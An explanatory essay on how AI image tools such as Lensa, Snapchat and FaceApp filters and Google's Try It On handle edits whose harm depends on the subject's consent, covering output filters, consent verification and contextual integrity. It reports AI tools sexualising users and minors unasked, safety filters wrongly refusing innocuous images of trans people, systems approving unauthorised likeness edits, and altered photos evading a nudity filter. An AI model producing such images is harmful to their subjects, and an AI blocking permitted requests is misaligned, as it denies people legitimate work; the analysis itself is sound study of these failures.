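# Evaluating AI features whose harm depends on the user and on the subject's consent

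## When the same output helps one person and violates another

Generative AI systems can alter a photograph of a real person, copy a voice from a recording or place a face in an invented scene. Whether the result does harm often depends on facts about people that the image or sound does not contain. The *user* is the person who asks for an output, and the *subject* is the real person whose face, body or voice appears in it. They may be the same person. *Non-consensual intimate imagery* (NCII) means nude or sexual images of a real person, including synthetic ones, that are made or shared without that person's consent. The best-known recent case involves Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examines Grok's sexualised edits of women.

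A developer who offers such a feature can make two opposite mistakes: blocking an output that the subject wanted or agreed to (a *false refusal*), or producing one that the subject did not agree to (a *harmful completion*). A harmful completion harms the subject, who may never have used the system.

### One edit in four situations

An edit that feminises a portrait softens the jaw and brow, narrows the waist and fills out the chest. Some trans women make edits like this to their own pictures. Vice spoke to several who retouch selfies with the consumer photo app Facetune to ease dysphoria, the distress that a mismatch between body and gender can cause. One of them, Noelle, was showing an edited picture to her surgeon because she wanted to look "just like an HD version of myself". But the article also describes the app as a double-edged sword.

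Surgeons produce similar pictures in the clinic. *Facial Feminization Surgery* describes DeepSurface AI's software, which lets a surgeon drag an icon along a spectrum from feminine to masculine for each region of a patient's face, or make one fine change, such as reducing the bump of the nose. Trans and nonbinary people appear to want such tools, since respondents in all three cohorts of *Assessing Preferences of Facial Appearance in Transgender and Gender Nonbinary Patients* rated them highly desirable. Evidence on how previews affect patients comes mainly from nose surgery. In the systematic review *Patient Perspective on Preoperative Simulation in Plastic Surgery*, 79.2% of patients who had a simulation were satisfied with the outcome of facial surgery, compared with 67.3% of controls, and 84.0% found that it helped them express what they wanted. Those figures may not apply to operations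 that change the whole face.

Suppose a former partner runs the same edit on a woman's photo to make her look more sexual, or a harasser runs it on a trans man's photo to make him look like a woman. The second picture may contain no nudity, so nudity can't explain what is wrong with it. The philosopher de Ruiter, quoted in *Deepfakes at Face Value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026), gives a better explanation, which is that such images portray people in ways that "go against their sense of self". The trans woman's edit of her own selfie brings the picture closer to her sense of self.

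| Situation | User | Subject | Does the subject consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-edit | Trans woman | The same woman | Yes |
| Surgical preview | Surgeon | Patient | Yes, for planning the operation |
| Edit by a former partner | Former partner | Woman in the photo | No |
| Harassment | Harasser | Trans man in the photo | No |

A rule that people may edit only their own likeness would stop the former partner and the harasser, but it would also stop the surgeon, who edits someone else's.

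### Why a filter on outputs must fail

Developers commonly use an output classifier, a model that checks generated content against a safety policy. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems, distinguishes it from an input classifier, which checks what goes into the system. An output classifier might receive only the finished portrait.

The photos in the table show different people, so this example uses the same photo for both requests. The trans woman uploads her selfie and asks for a more feminine version. Her former partner uploads the same selfie, types the same words and gets the same picture. Any rule based only on the output picture must allow both requests or refuse both, although hers should be allowed and his refused. An input classifier can't distinguish them either, because the uploaded photo and the wording are also identical.

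Let *p* be the share of requests for this picture in which the subject agreed, *a* the loss from a false refusal and *b* the loss from a harmful completion. Blocking every request gives an average loss of *pa*, and allowing every request gives (1 − *p*)*b*. Blocking at random with probability *q* gives *qpa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*b*, which always lies between those two losses, so randomising never beats the smaller of them. The best available rule blocks when (1 − *p*)*b* is larger than *pa*. It still makes mistakes as long as some subjects agreed and others did not, and reading the pixels more accurately does not reduce them. *p* also varies with the setting, so it is presumably close to one in a surgeon's consulting room and lower on a public chatbot.

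A filter can guess at the circumstances of a real picture from clues such as the framing of a selfie or a clinic's wall in the background, and it may do better than chance over many different pictures. But the framing doesn't distinguish a user who took the selfie from a former partner who has a copy, because it is the same in both copies.

In a purer example, Kirkpatrick imagines a pornographic actor who has consented to a scene that is already widely available. Someone re-enacts it frame by frame with a body double, then puts the actor's face on the double, so that nobody can tell the copy from the original. The copy reveals nothing new, yet Kirkpatrick argues that making it wrongs the actor, much as a creditor wrongs a debtor by forging a cheque for exactly the sum owed. On this view, the wrong is taking over a decision that belonged to someone else, so nobody could detect it by inspecting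 the content.

The same problem arises with text. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) expresses the judgement that a request is harmful, H, as H = h(T, I, C), where T is the text of the request, I the intent behind it and C the context of use, including authorisation, role and target. Requests to analyse a malicious program during an authorised investigation and to adapt it for an attack can use the same vocabulary but call for opposite decisions. The formula is conceptual and nobody has estimated it from data, but it includes the intent and context that an output filter lacks.

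Current systems can often take consent into account once they are told whether it was given. In *Consent as Continuing Governance*, Ren (2026) gave five commercial systems a picture of the researcher's own face with a written permission record, and varied the record. When given an explicit rule that any use required valid authorisation, the systems approved all 60 authorised requests in the main English-language test. In 540 runs without valid authorisation, they approved none. Without the rule, they complied with 12 of 75 unauthorised requests. This was a pilot with one subject, and Ren typed the records into the prompt, so it did not test how a system would obtain a true record.

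### What valid consent requires

*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) traces the standard account of consent in medical ethics, under which consent is valid if the person has the capacity to decide, has adequate information and chooses voluntarily. European data protection law also requires consent to be specific to a purpose and lets people withdraw it at any time. *Yes* (Im, Dimond and colleagues, 2021) draws a similar list from feminist work on sexual consent and adds that consent should be unburdensome, meaning that saying no must not be so hard that people give in and say yes.

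To be informed, the surgeon's patient must know what the software will do with her face and who will keep the scan. Her consent covers planning the operation, but not the clinic's advertising. Ren built this distinction into the pilot, where permission for a portrait in a conference programme did not extend to a skincare advertisement. The patient can also withdraw her consent, after which the surgeon should make no more previews. Withdrawal is less effective for pictures that have already been shared. As Im and colleagues point out, people cannot call back an intimate image once someone has published it.

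Specificity also explains why consent to making an image is not consent to sharing it. A woman who lets her partner take or edit an intimate photo has agreed to be seen by one person she knows. Publishing the photo exposes her to strangers, employers and relatives, whom she did not have in mind when she agreed. Im and colleagues describe "revenge porn" as a violation of specificity, and federal law makes the same distinction in the U.S. Code section *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images* (2022).

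Scholars disagree about whether making an image of someone without their consent wrongs them if nobody ever shares it. Kirkpatrick thinks it does, because people have an interest in deciding who may use their face as raw material, whether or not they ever find out. The philosophers Story and Jenkins, whom Kirkpatrick discusses, think it is not obvious that making deepfake pornography and keeping it private is inherently wrong. Kirkpatrick concedes that intuitions reach a stalemate here. Established usage leans towards the stricter view. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) places non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) within image-based sexual abuse, a term that covers non-consensual creation as well as distribution. If only sharing wrongs the subject, a check at the point of publication might be enough, but if making the image also wrongs them, a check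 is needed before the system produces anything.

AI makes that earlier check on consent harder. A person asked to pose for a photographer has some chance to refuse, but someone can make a deepfake without involving its subject. The law note *From Consent to Control* (2025) argues that deepfakes strain legal frameworks built on consent for this reason. Pistilli and Trevelin see a related problem with open-ended permissions. A voice actor who records for audiobooks cannot foresee every sentence that a model might later speak in that voice, including political endorsements and hate speech. Asking the actor about one particular output reduces this problem because the actor can know what they are agreeing to.

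Owning a file also doesn't amount to having permission. A former partner who took the photo may well own its copyright but still lacks the woman's consent to the edit. In Ren's pilot, when no licence existed, a note describing the picture as AI-generated raised approvals from 0 of 29 runs to 5 of 30. Approvals rose to 8 of 30 when the note also named the requester as the file's copyright holder.

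### Why children fall outside the problem

The discussion so far assumes a subject who could have consented. Children cannot consent to sexual imagery of themselves because they lack the capacity that valid consent requires, and no parent or other adult can consent for them. No change of user, purpose or paperwork makes the output acceptable. An output filter fails when the same picture is acceptable in one case and a violation in another. That cannot happen here, so a flat prohibition produces no false refusals. A filter can still misjudge the age of the person in a picture, but that mistake is unrelated to consent. U.S. law has a similar structure. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* that the act's publication offences involving minors lack the consent elements of those involving adults.

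The exclusion concerns sexual imagery, so it does not cover a selfie in which a fifteen-year-old trans girl softens her jaw. An edit that also sexualises her body is prohibited, even if she asks for it herself.

### What contextual integrity adds to consent

Consent is one person's decision. Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, has developed a broader account of privacy, in which a flow of information breaches privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from, such as healthcare, education or friendship. She proposed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, which older theories had not explained satisfactorily.

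Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the *transmission principle*, which is the condition under which the information moves. Such conditions include the subject's consent, confidentiality, notice and legal compulsion. In the clinic, a preview image of a patient's face passes between patient and surgeon in confidence. If the surgeon posts the same image on social media, the recipient changes and the image is no longer confidential.

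Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that better privacy notices cannot fix a model of consent that requires people to understand every relevant fact when they agree. On this view, a patient's signature on a broad release form would not settle whether the clinic may publish her preview. The effect on medicine would also matter, because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, endangering their own health and that of others. The same reasoning can count against the subject's wishes, as when doctors report an infectious disease to the health authorities.

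The theory fits the former partner less well. He may have received the photo with the woman's consent, and if he edits it on his own computer and shows nobody, no information reaches anyone new, but the use has changed. Nissenbaum reports that her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add use as a further parameter, and that she is increasingly persuaded. Adding it would make the private edit a breach. Otherwise, the objection to the edit depends more on Kirkpatrick's argument about authority over one's own image.

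It can also be unclear whose norms should count. Nissenbaum starts from a presumption in favour of established norms because she thinks they usually reflect a settled compromise, but she acknowledges the criticism that some norms persist because they suit the powerful. Trans people have reason to take that criticism seriously, since the established norm in a setting can be to treat a feminised selfie as a joke or a deception. She answers that an examination of the interests at stake, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting can override the presumption. The same examination is possible where a practice has no clear precedent, as with many AI features.

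### Four ways to respond

A developer who accepts that the picture alone cannot show whether the output is harmful has four broad options, which differ in the information the system needs.

The developer can refuse the feature to everyone. The system then needs a definition of the forbidden output and a way to recognise it, but no facts about the user or the subject. All four of our situations would end in refusal.

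*Self-attestation* means accepting the user's unchecked statement that they are the subject or have the subject's permission. A tick box is enough to collect the statement. The system must record what the user stated, but this doesn't show whether the statement is true. Ren's pilot included a requester who claimed verbal permission without any record of it, and Ren's rule called for requesting verification.

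*Consent verification* is a check, before the system produces the output, that the subject has agreed to it. It requires establishing who the subject is, whether the agreement came from that person, which use it covers and whether it is still in force. For a self-edit, the system might match the photo to the user's face and add a *liveness check*, a test that a live person, not a photo or recording, is in front of the camera. When the user is not the subject, the system needs another source for the subject's agreement. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) proposes a registry in which people set conditions, which they can later change or revoke, for the use of their work, likeness or style. A software agent would compare each request with those conditions, and generation would go ahead only if the request met them.

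*Context inference* means estimating, from the request, the image, the account or the setting, whether the subject consents and what the output is for. The system doesn't need proof of consent, but its developer must know how reliably the available signs indicate it. Some settings narrow the possibilities considerably. Nissenbaum observes that in healthcare one can usually assume the data describe the patient, and software that runs only in surgeons' clinics can rely on the same assumption. A general chatbot that receives a selfie and the words "make her more feminine" has much less evidence of consent or purpose.

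## Gender-swap filters and Lensa's avatars

In May 2019 the messaging app Snapchat released a pair of filters that made a face look more feminine or more masculine with one tap. FaceApp, a photo editor, had offered a similar "gender swap" since 2017. In late 2022 the photo app Lensa began generating entirely new portraits from users' selfies. Many trans people valued these tools because the pictures matched their gender identity. But the tools also accepted photos of other people, and Lensa gave some users sexualised pictures of themselves that they hadn't asked for.

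### What the filters change in a face

WHYY's *In gender-swap photo filters, some trans people see therapy* (2019) describes a feminine Snapchat filter that removes a beard, smooths the face and jaw and adds long hair around the shoulders, and a masculine one that produces a square jaw, a heavy brow and stubble. The filters follow a moving face in real time if it is at a usable angle, and the software doesn't need to identify the person. Goetz, in *Swapping Gender is a Snap(chat)*, notes that the masculine filter alters whichever face in the photograph the user selects. People soon tried the filters on politicians, footballers and celebrities, according to Axios' *Snapchat’s new gender-changing filter provokes strong reactions* (2019).

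FaceApp alters similar facial features. Who What Wear's *FaceApp Isn't Just for Fun Filters* lists sharper jawlines, added facial hair, softer cheeks and longer hair. Later versions let users choose which parts of the face to change. Bela Curcio, a trans man, preferred that tool to the standard swap because he wanted to know what he would actually look like. FaceApp didn't require a selfie. The Next Web (2020) traced one gender-swapped picture on Reddit to what appeared to be a portrait from Biography.com.

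Snapchat and FaceApp apply a general idea of a male or female face, which can be a poor guide to a particular person. A trans woman writing for The Daily Dot, who had taken oestrogen for just over three years, tried Snapchat's masculine filter on a selfie. It widened her jaw, and the result did not look like her before her transition, when her face was soft and slim. FaceApp gave Asher Wang, a trans man of Asian descent, a lot of facial hair that he expects never to grow. Refinery29 (2017) reported a broader objection from the intersex activist Pidgeon Pagonis, who said such apps encourage the false belief that everyone's gender has a recognisable opposite.

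### Relief, mockery and dysphoria

An inaccurate picture could still matter a lot to the person in it. Wang first used FaceApp on a day of severe dysphoria. He told Who What Wear that he felt better immediately, although he took almost a year to conclude that he was trans. Bernie Wagenblast, a radio journalist who recorded train announcements for New York's subway, uploaded a selfie in 2017 and saw herself realistically portrayed as a woman for the first time. She posted the result on Facebook as a joke. After reading a few affirming comments, she thought she might have more support than she had expected, and she later transitioned.

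Other trans people disliked seeing the filters become a craze. "My gender's not a costume," Bailey Coffman, a trans woman from New York, told WHYY. She said silly posts made light of what she had lost and fought for, though she also saw some possibility in playing with the filters. In VICE's *Snapchat’s Gender-Swapping Photo Filters Can Result in Real Transphobia*, Lisbeth Plague said that watching cisgender people (people who are not trans) use the filter made her dysphoric, and that she was afraid someone she knew would press her to try it.

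A filter can also upset a user who fully consents to editing their own face. A trans person who cannot get hormone therapy, or does not want it, may be distressed to see the face they feel they should have. In an informal Twitter poll by the writer Sam Riedel, 24% of trans respondents said FaceApp made them feel "all kinds of dysphoric". The poll cannot show how common the reaction was among trans people generally, but Manning's article *FaceApp’s gender swap is playing mind games with trans users* also reported difficult and strong emotions.

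Rebecca, a trans woman who spoke to VICE, enjoyed Snapchat's filter because it eased her dysphoria. She objected to cisgender people who used it to make transphobic jokes or to mislead others on dating apps. Her complaint shows a limit of consent as a test. A man who feminises his own selfie for a joke is both user and subject, so the edit would pass even a perfect check of the subject's consent. But the trans people who see the post and feel mocked are not in the picture, and neither are the people he deceives with it on a dating app.

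Withdrawing the filter would have prevented the jokes at Rebecca's expense, but it would have taken away something that helped her. A rule against mocking or deceptive posts fits her complaint better, though it would apply after the edit and depend on moderators understanding the joke. Josh Langdon, a lawyer who represents trans clients, thought Snapchat should have consulted trans people before the release. The company responded to the criticism by saying that identity was "deeply personal" and that it wanted to offer a diverse range of effects.

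Neither VICE nor WHYY reports a case in which someone ran a trans person's photo through the filter to reverse their transition. The Daily Dot writer's experiment shows how easily someone could do it, but she chose to make that picture herself.

### Lensa's portraits

Prisma Labs launched the Magic Avatars feature in its Lensa app in November 2022. A user uploaded 10 to 20 selfies, chose "male", "female" or "other" and paid a small fee. The app then used Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, to make 50 to 200 portraits in themes such as "Rock Star" and "Fairy Princess". Miltner (2024) reports in *A.I. is holding a mirror to our society* that users spent more than $29 million on the app in 12 days. Snapchat's filter alters a face already in the picture, whereas Lensa could also invent the body, clothes and pose.

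Some trans users found the results moving. Junia Joplin, a pastor in Toronto who began her transition at 39, gave the app snapshots from her teens and asked for female portraits. She told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that seeing "young June" made it easier to imagine herself as a girl. Abbie Zeek, a trans stage manager in Australia, asked a friend which of her portraits were true to life. Zeek burst into tears because the woman in those pictures looked like her and like the woman she wanted to be. The artist Jake Elwes, interviewed in *‘Magic’ AI Avatars Are Already Losing Their Charm* (O'Brien, 2022), attributed this "trans euphoria" to the gender menu, which let users state their gender so the app did not have to infer it from the photos.

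The menu worked less well for Philip Li, a non-binary British-Chinese artist who chose "other", an option that gave the app no information about the body Li wanted to see. Lensa added breasts, softened Li's jaw and thinned their limbs, which Li recognised as a stereotype of small Asian women.

Many women complained that the app had sexualised them. Sarah White, a technology executive, told O'Brien that she had bought 350 images in three batches. She had uploaded only photos in which she was fully clothed, yet several of the portraits were topless, and most enlarged her breasts, narrowed her waist or exaggerated her body in other ways. Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, counted 14 topless pictures among her 100 avatars and another 16 in skimpy clothes and sexualised poses. Miltner recounts Heikkilä's suspicion that the model was reacting to her Asian features. A colleague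 of Chinese heritage had similar results, while a white colleague received far fewer such pictures. Heikkilä still got female nudes when she chose "male". Anna Horn, a Black doctoral student, complained instead that many of her portraits looked like white women. These accounts show that the problem affected more than one user, but not how often Lensa made such pictures.

### Agreeing to a portrait

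White, Heikkilä and Horn had all used their own photos. If Lensa had asked them to declare that they were the people in the pictures, they could have done so truthfully, and a face match with a liveness check should have confirmed it. These checks would not have prevented any of the images they complained about. White had agreed to let an app make portraits of her, but not topless ones. She could not have known what the model would produce, so her consent to the feature was not informed or specific consent to nudes.

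Prisma's spokesperson told O'Brien that results "highly depend on the quality of inputs", which is a weak answer to someone who uploaded only clothed photos. White did not want the company to withdraw the feature, since she said there were probably a hundred pictures she would have loved to have if they had been appropriate below the shoulders.

An output filter is more useful here than in the case of the former partner with a copied selfie, because White received a picture different from the one she had requested. A filter could block nudity that nobody had asked for without having to establish consent. Context reports that Prisma updated the app in December 2022 to screen out explicit results more effectively. But a nudity filter would still miss Horn's whitened face and Li's thinned limbs. To prevent those changes, users would need to be able to specify how the app should depict their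 skin and body, or reject a draft before it made the rest of the portraits.

Lensa told users to upload pictures of themselves, but other people's photos worked too. *The Guardian* uploaded photos of three dead women, the aviator Amelia Earhart, the feminist writer Betty Friedan and the politician Shirley Chisholm. Miltner reports that the app returned Earhart naked on what looked like a bed and Friedan as a young woman in a slip dress. TechCrunch found that images altered in Photoshop got past the explicit-content filter, and warned that anyone with a phone and a few dollars could make pornographic images of celebrities or private individuals. Users could delete unwanted pictures of themselves, but someone whose photo another person had uploaded might never learn that the pictures existed.

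*WIRED*'s Olivia Snow tested the adults-only rule with photos from her own childhood and adolescence, and the app returned nudes. A ban on sexual images of minors would cover this result and still let Joplin make her non-sexual portraits from teenage snapshots. But requiring photos to match the user's current face could exclude her, because identity checks can fail for trans people whose appearance has changed.

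Miltner studied how the press covered this story. She analysed 135 English-language articles from 11 countries, published between November 2022 and July 2023, and sorted them by theme, placing some under more than one. Exploitative data practices appeared in 75 articles, biased content in 63 and users' behaviour in 50. She argues that even critical journalists treated the harms as inevitable, because they accepted the company's explanation that the model merely reflected society. The only remedy they usually offered was to stop using the app.

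Miltner objects that this advice puts the burden on the people harmed. The advice is also useless to a subject who never used the app. Prisma's change to its filter supports her view that design choices mattered. But her percentages describe newspaper articles, so they don't show how many users received sexualised portraits.

### How image models pictured trans people

In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) measured the problem more systematically, using prompts about invented people. They put identity terms such as "transgender woman" and "nonbinary person" into ten templates to make 231 prompts, then generated four images per prompt with each of DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Six annotators labelled 984 of the images for features such as nudity, photorealism, flags and text.

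Nudity, including implied nudity, appeared in 12% of the images for trans terms and 14% of those for "two-spirit", an identity among Indigenous North Americans. Both rates were significantly higher than the rate for prompts such as "a woman", which leave trans status unstated (p = .016 and p = .009). Prompts that said "cisgender" produced nudity 8% of the time, so the researchers suspect that the word "gender" may have triggered some of it. Text or symbols appeared in 28% of the images for non-binary terms, significantly more often than in images for prompts that leave trans status unstated.

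The models' safety filters created a second problem for trans people by blocking innocuous images of them while letting sexual ones through. Stable Diffusion replaced images it marked as unsafe with black squares, and "transgender" was the identity most often affected. One blocked prompt was "Transgender man at a corporate event". DALL·E 2 refused several prompts about a smiling trans or cisgender person stroking a dog, perhaps because its filter reacted to "stroking" next to an identity term. Yet Stable Diffusion still produced graphic images of genitalia.

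The researchers also surveyed 35 non-cisgender people who knew something about AI and asked them to rate seven ways of handling such prompts. Ignoring the identity terms was very unpopular. A warning label also scored badly on average, although a minority found it fairly satisfactory. Respondents much preferred training the models on more images of non-cisgender people, but some worried about the safety of a labelled dataset of a marginalised group. Respondents also wanted to customise the images, which would address Li's complaint, but Ungless and colleagues acknowledge that this could also help people make more harmful images. Thirty of the 35 respondents were white, and none of the four people interviewed afterwards was a trans woman.

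Stable Diffusion 2.1, a later version, had related faults in late 2023. For *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) interviewed 14 users about images of people who shared their gender or nationality. One of the three non-binary participants called the people in the non-binary set "women-lite". A computer comparison supported the remark, scoring the set's similarity to images of women at 0.64 to 0.78 and to images of men at 0.38 to 0.46. A woman from Venezuela was furious to find that the model had blacked out eight of the 50 pictures of Venezuelan women as unsafe and that some of the others were sexualised.

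All of these figures describe models that developers have since replaced, so the 12% is not a reliable estimate for today's systems. Studies from 2025 show that some related difficulties persisted. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025) describes work with queer artists, one of whom tried 24 times to generate images of "intimacy" with DALL·E 3. Its moderation system refused five of the attempts. The artist laid the results over a photo of two men kissing at a protest and left gaps for the refusals, to comment on which kinds of intimacy the system would show.

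Counting non-binary people in generated pictures is difficult. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used a vision model to label the gender of 5,675,715 depicted people, and the model labelled only 332 as non-binary. The low count may reflect the labelling more than the pictures, because a person can be non-binary without their face showing it. Researchers can instead name the identity in the prompt and compare how people rate the results. Raters in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) thought men described in positive terms looked more heavily filtered than non-binary people described in either positive or negative terms. None of these results shows how often a current app sexualises a trans user's own photo.

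### Previews in the clinic

A patient who previews her operation in the consulting room can watch the surgeon alter the image and agree or object to each change. A Lensa customer could not do this because the app delivered a hundred finished portraits at once.

Some clinics already routinely offer previews of facial feminisation surgery (FFS). At Facialteam, which specialises in this surgery, three specialists make more than 50 simulations a month from clinical photographs, according to its *Virtual FFS*. The company's page *Gender Swap Apps vs FFS* calls consumer apps entertaining but unreliable because they do not consider a person's bone structure. Facialteam has a commercial interest in that comparison, though it also warns patients that its own simulation cannot guarantee a result.

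*Assessing Preferences of Facial Appearance in Transgender and Gender Nonbinary Patients* found that 40 of the 51 people who answered a question about previews thought an image series or a simulation app would be very or extremely useful before facial surgery. Only about a third of the patients contacted took part, and all of them had already had some gender-affirming surgery, so they may have been unusually interested. Trans women mostly preferred feminine features, while non-binary patients chose features from across the range. Software that adjusts each part of the face separately can accommodate this mix better than a single button marked "other".

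*Facial Feminization Surgery* reported in 2023 that nobody had studied AI previews for feminisation, and warned that they could lower satisfaction if patients expected exactly what they had seen. In *Patient Perspective on Preoperative Simulation in Plastic Surgery*, 106 of 143 facial patients said that the outcome matched the simulation, and about a quarter did not. *Three-Dimensional Simulation Accuracy and Patient Satisfaction With Rhinoplasty* (Yamamichi, Nakanishi and Chen, 2025) found that, among 38 people who had had nose surgery, those with more accurate previews tended to be more satisfied (ρ = 0.66). The correlation does not prove that accuracy caused the satisfaction, since patients who like their new nose may also judge it closer to the picture.

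A preview can also look convincing without being accurate. *Turn Your Vision into Reality* describes a simulator trained on before-and-after photos of 3,030 patients. When 101 people tried to tell its images from photos of real results, they were right 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The test shows that the images look real, but not that a given patient will end up with the nose in her preview. A realistic image may make her more confident of that result than she should be.

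Previews may influence which procedures patients choose. In one group of 75 facial patients in the systematic review, 39 said the surgeon had suggested changes during the session that they had not considered, and 31 of those 39 adopted them. Some may have welcomed the advice, but a patient who agreed to preview the operation she had in mind may end up choosing a larger one.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Facial Aesthetic Surgery* recommends that surgeons present AI simulations as illustrations of what is possible. Treating them as predictions could worsen distress in vulnerable patients, such as those with body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance. The model and prompt also matter. In *Text-Guided Inpainting for Aesthetic Prediction in Orthofacial Surgery*, researchers had DALL·E 3 redraw women's profiles with "the most attractive actresses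 as a reference". A surgeon who showed a patient such a picture would need to explain how it was made, because she had agreed to a preview of her own operation and the prompt used other women's faces as a reference.

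## Google's tool for trying on clothes

On 20 May 2025 Google released Try It On, a shopping tool that takes a photo of a person and shows them wearing clothes sold online. Three days later *The Atlantic* reported that the tool had added breasts to pictures of the US vice president, the Pope and people under 18. Like Lensa, the software had to generate body parts the photo did not show. But Google built it for one everyday purpose and tried to prevent misuse by excluding some garments, barring children's photos and telling users whose picture to upload.

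### Dressing a photo

Google's *Shop with AI Mode, use AI to buy and try clothes on* introduced the tool as an experiment in Search Labs, where people can test unfinished features. A shopper uploads a full-length photo and taps an icon on a listing for a shirt, skirt, dress or pair of trousers. An image model trained for fashion generates a picture of the person in the photo wearing the garment, accounting for how the fabric folds and stretches on different bodies. Buckley (2025), in *Try on styles with AI, jump on great prices and more*, announced the general US release that July. Jones (2026), in *Harajuku, Victorian or Palazzo*, reports that the tool reached New Zealand a year later.

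When new clothes expose skin that the old ones covered, the model has to make up what was underneath. Timothy Beck Werth, a technology editor at Mashable, compared the tool's pictures with photos he had taken in a shop's dressing room. In his review, republished by Creative Collaboration as *I tried Google's new 'Try it on' AI shopping tool* (2025), he found that polo shirts looked much as they did in real life, although the tool tended to make him slimmer. When he tried a low-cut pink midi dress, the tool removed most of his shirt and gave him chest hair, a result he called "mortifyingly accurate". When he chose a pink women's sweater, the tool padded his chest.

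Morris (2025) also reported in *Google will now let U.S. residents virtually try on clothes* that the tool made its testers look thinner. Google warned users that fit and appearance would not be exact.

### What The Atlantic found

For *Google's New AI Puts Breasts on Minors—And J. D. Vance* (2025), journalists at *The Atlantic* uploaded pictures of Vice President Vance, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Abraham Lincoln, Pope Leo XIV and Michelangelo's statue of David. They dressed them in linen shirts and three-piece suits, and some of the results looked good. When the journalists chose clothes designed for women, the tool gave the men breasts, not only with a mesh shirt and a low-cut top but even with an ordinary T-shirt.

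The tool also repeatedly enlarged women's breasts or added breasts that the original photo did not show. The journalists uploaded a photo of Angela Merkel, the former German chancellor, in a red blazer and picked an almost transparent mesh top. The tool showed her wearing it over a black bra, with an invented chest. It also added breasts in photos the journalists uploaded of themselves from when they were under 18.

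The tool rejected products labelled as swimsuits or lingerie, photos of young schoolchildren and photos of certain prominent people, including Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

Shopifreaks' *Google introduces shopping to AI Mode* (2025) suggests that the tool was changing bodies to match the models in retailers' photos and gender stereotypes. That could explain why women's clothes changed men's chests, though Werth's picture in the pink dress shows that they didn't always do so. *The Atlantic*'s journalists chose the photos they tested, so their results show that the tool could alter bodies in this way, but not how often it did so for ordinary shoppers.

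A Google spokesperson told Mashable that the company had "strong protections", including blocks on sensitive types of clothing and on uploads of "clearly identifiable minors". The spokesperson said image generation would not always get things right, but Google would keep improving the tool. Werth was sympathetic to Google, pointing out that the journalists had broken its rules by uploading the underage photos. He suspected that almost any image generator would have done the same. He was right about the rules, but a safeguard against forbidden uploads is useful only if it works when someone breaks the rules. The tool would presumably have treated the same photos the same way if a stranger had uploaded them.

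### What each safeguard can detect

Software can apply a list of excluded garments without any information about the person in the photo, because a shop's listing usually labels the type of garment. The reviewer in TechRadar's *I tried Google's new AI try-on feature* found no usable swimwear but could try on shorts, as well as costumes that looked enough like regular clothes. These labels are a rough guide to how revealing a picture will be. A mesh top counts as a top, though it can show more of the body than a one-piece swimsuit. They also don't cover what is printed on a garment. Information Age reported that one person generated a picture of themselves in a T-shirt with a sexual slogan.

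A list of blocked garments can still reduce total harm, even though it doesn't identify who has consented. Suppose the subject has agreed in 95% of requests for every garment. By the earlier comparison of losses, blocking a garment then makes sense only if a harmful completion is more than 19 times as bad as a false refusal. A picture of an unwilling person in a linen shirt probably doesn't meet that threshold, but one of her in lingerie might. Subjects may also agree less often to lingerie requests, which would strengthen the case for blocking them.

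The filter for minors has to estimate age from appearance. *The Atlantic*'s results suggest that it caught young children but could miss older minors, which fits Google's phrase "clearly identifiable". A stricter filter would catch more older minors but also block more adults who look young.

Google bars all photos of children, which is broader than a ban on sexual images of them. A parent who wants to see a school shirt on a nine-year-old therefore gets a false refusal. The broader rule is easier to defend because the tool had added breasts to men in an ordinary T-shirt, so limiting children to innocuous garments might not have prevented sexualised pictures.

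Refusing Trump's photo involves a simple inference about context. Almost nobody who uploads a picture of Trump is Trump, so a system that recognises him can infer that the user is probably someone else. But the tool accepted photos of Vance, Altman and the Pope, and the same reasoning doesn't protect a private person whose face the system is unlikely to recognise.

The remaining safeguard is the instruction about whose photo to use. According to Information Age, the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee tested the tool at its launch and found an "obvious downside", which was that nothing forced users to choose a picture of themselves. Google's policy, as *The Atlantic* reported it, also allowed images that users had permission to use. Both versions rely on self-attestation, and neither detects misuse. The instruction may make an honest user think twice, and it gives Google a reason to act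 if someone complains, but the subject may not know there is anything to complain about.

### One top, four people

Suppose four users choose the same low-cut women's top, and each time the tool adds breasts. The first is a trans woman who uploads her own photo and wants to see herself with a fuller chest. Trans people have described relief at similar pictures from FaceApp and Lensa. The second is a man who wants to see the top on his body as it is. The third uploads a photo of a woman without her knowledge, and the fourth uploads a photo of a child.

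| Person in the photo | Suitable response | Garment list, low-cut top | Garment list, bikini | Other safeguard that might help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trans woman, the user | Make the picture | Allows | Refuses | None needed for the top |
| Man, the user | Make it without adding breasts | Allows | Refuses | None of Google's |
| Absent woman | Refuse | Allows | Refuses | Permission rule, if the user obeys it |
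| Child | Refuse | Allows | Refuses | Age filter, if it recognises a child |

The garment list allows the top and blocks the bikini, but it applies the same rule to everyone. If it allows the top, the trans woman gets the picture she wanted and the tool fails the other three. If it also blocked the top, it would protect the absent woman and the child, but the trans woman would lose her picture, and the man would lose the preview along with the unwanted breasts. Even excluding swimwear has a drawback, since the trans woman and the man might each have good reason to preview a swimsuit before buying one.

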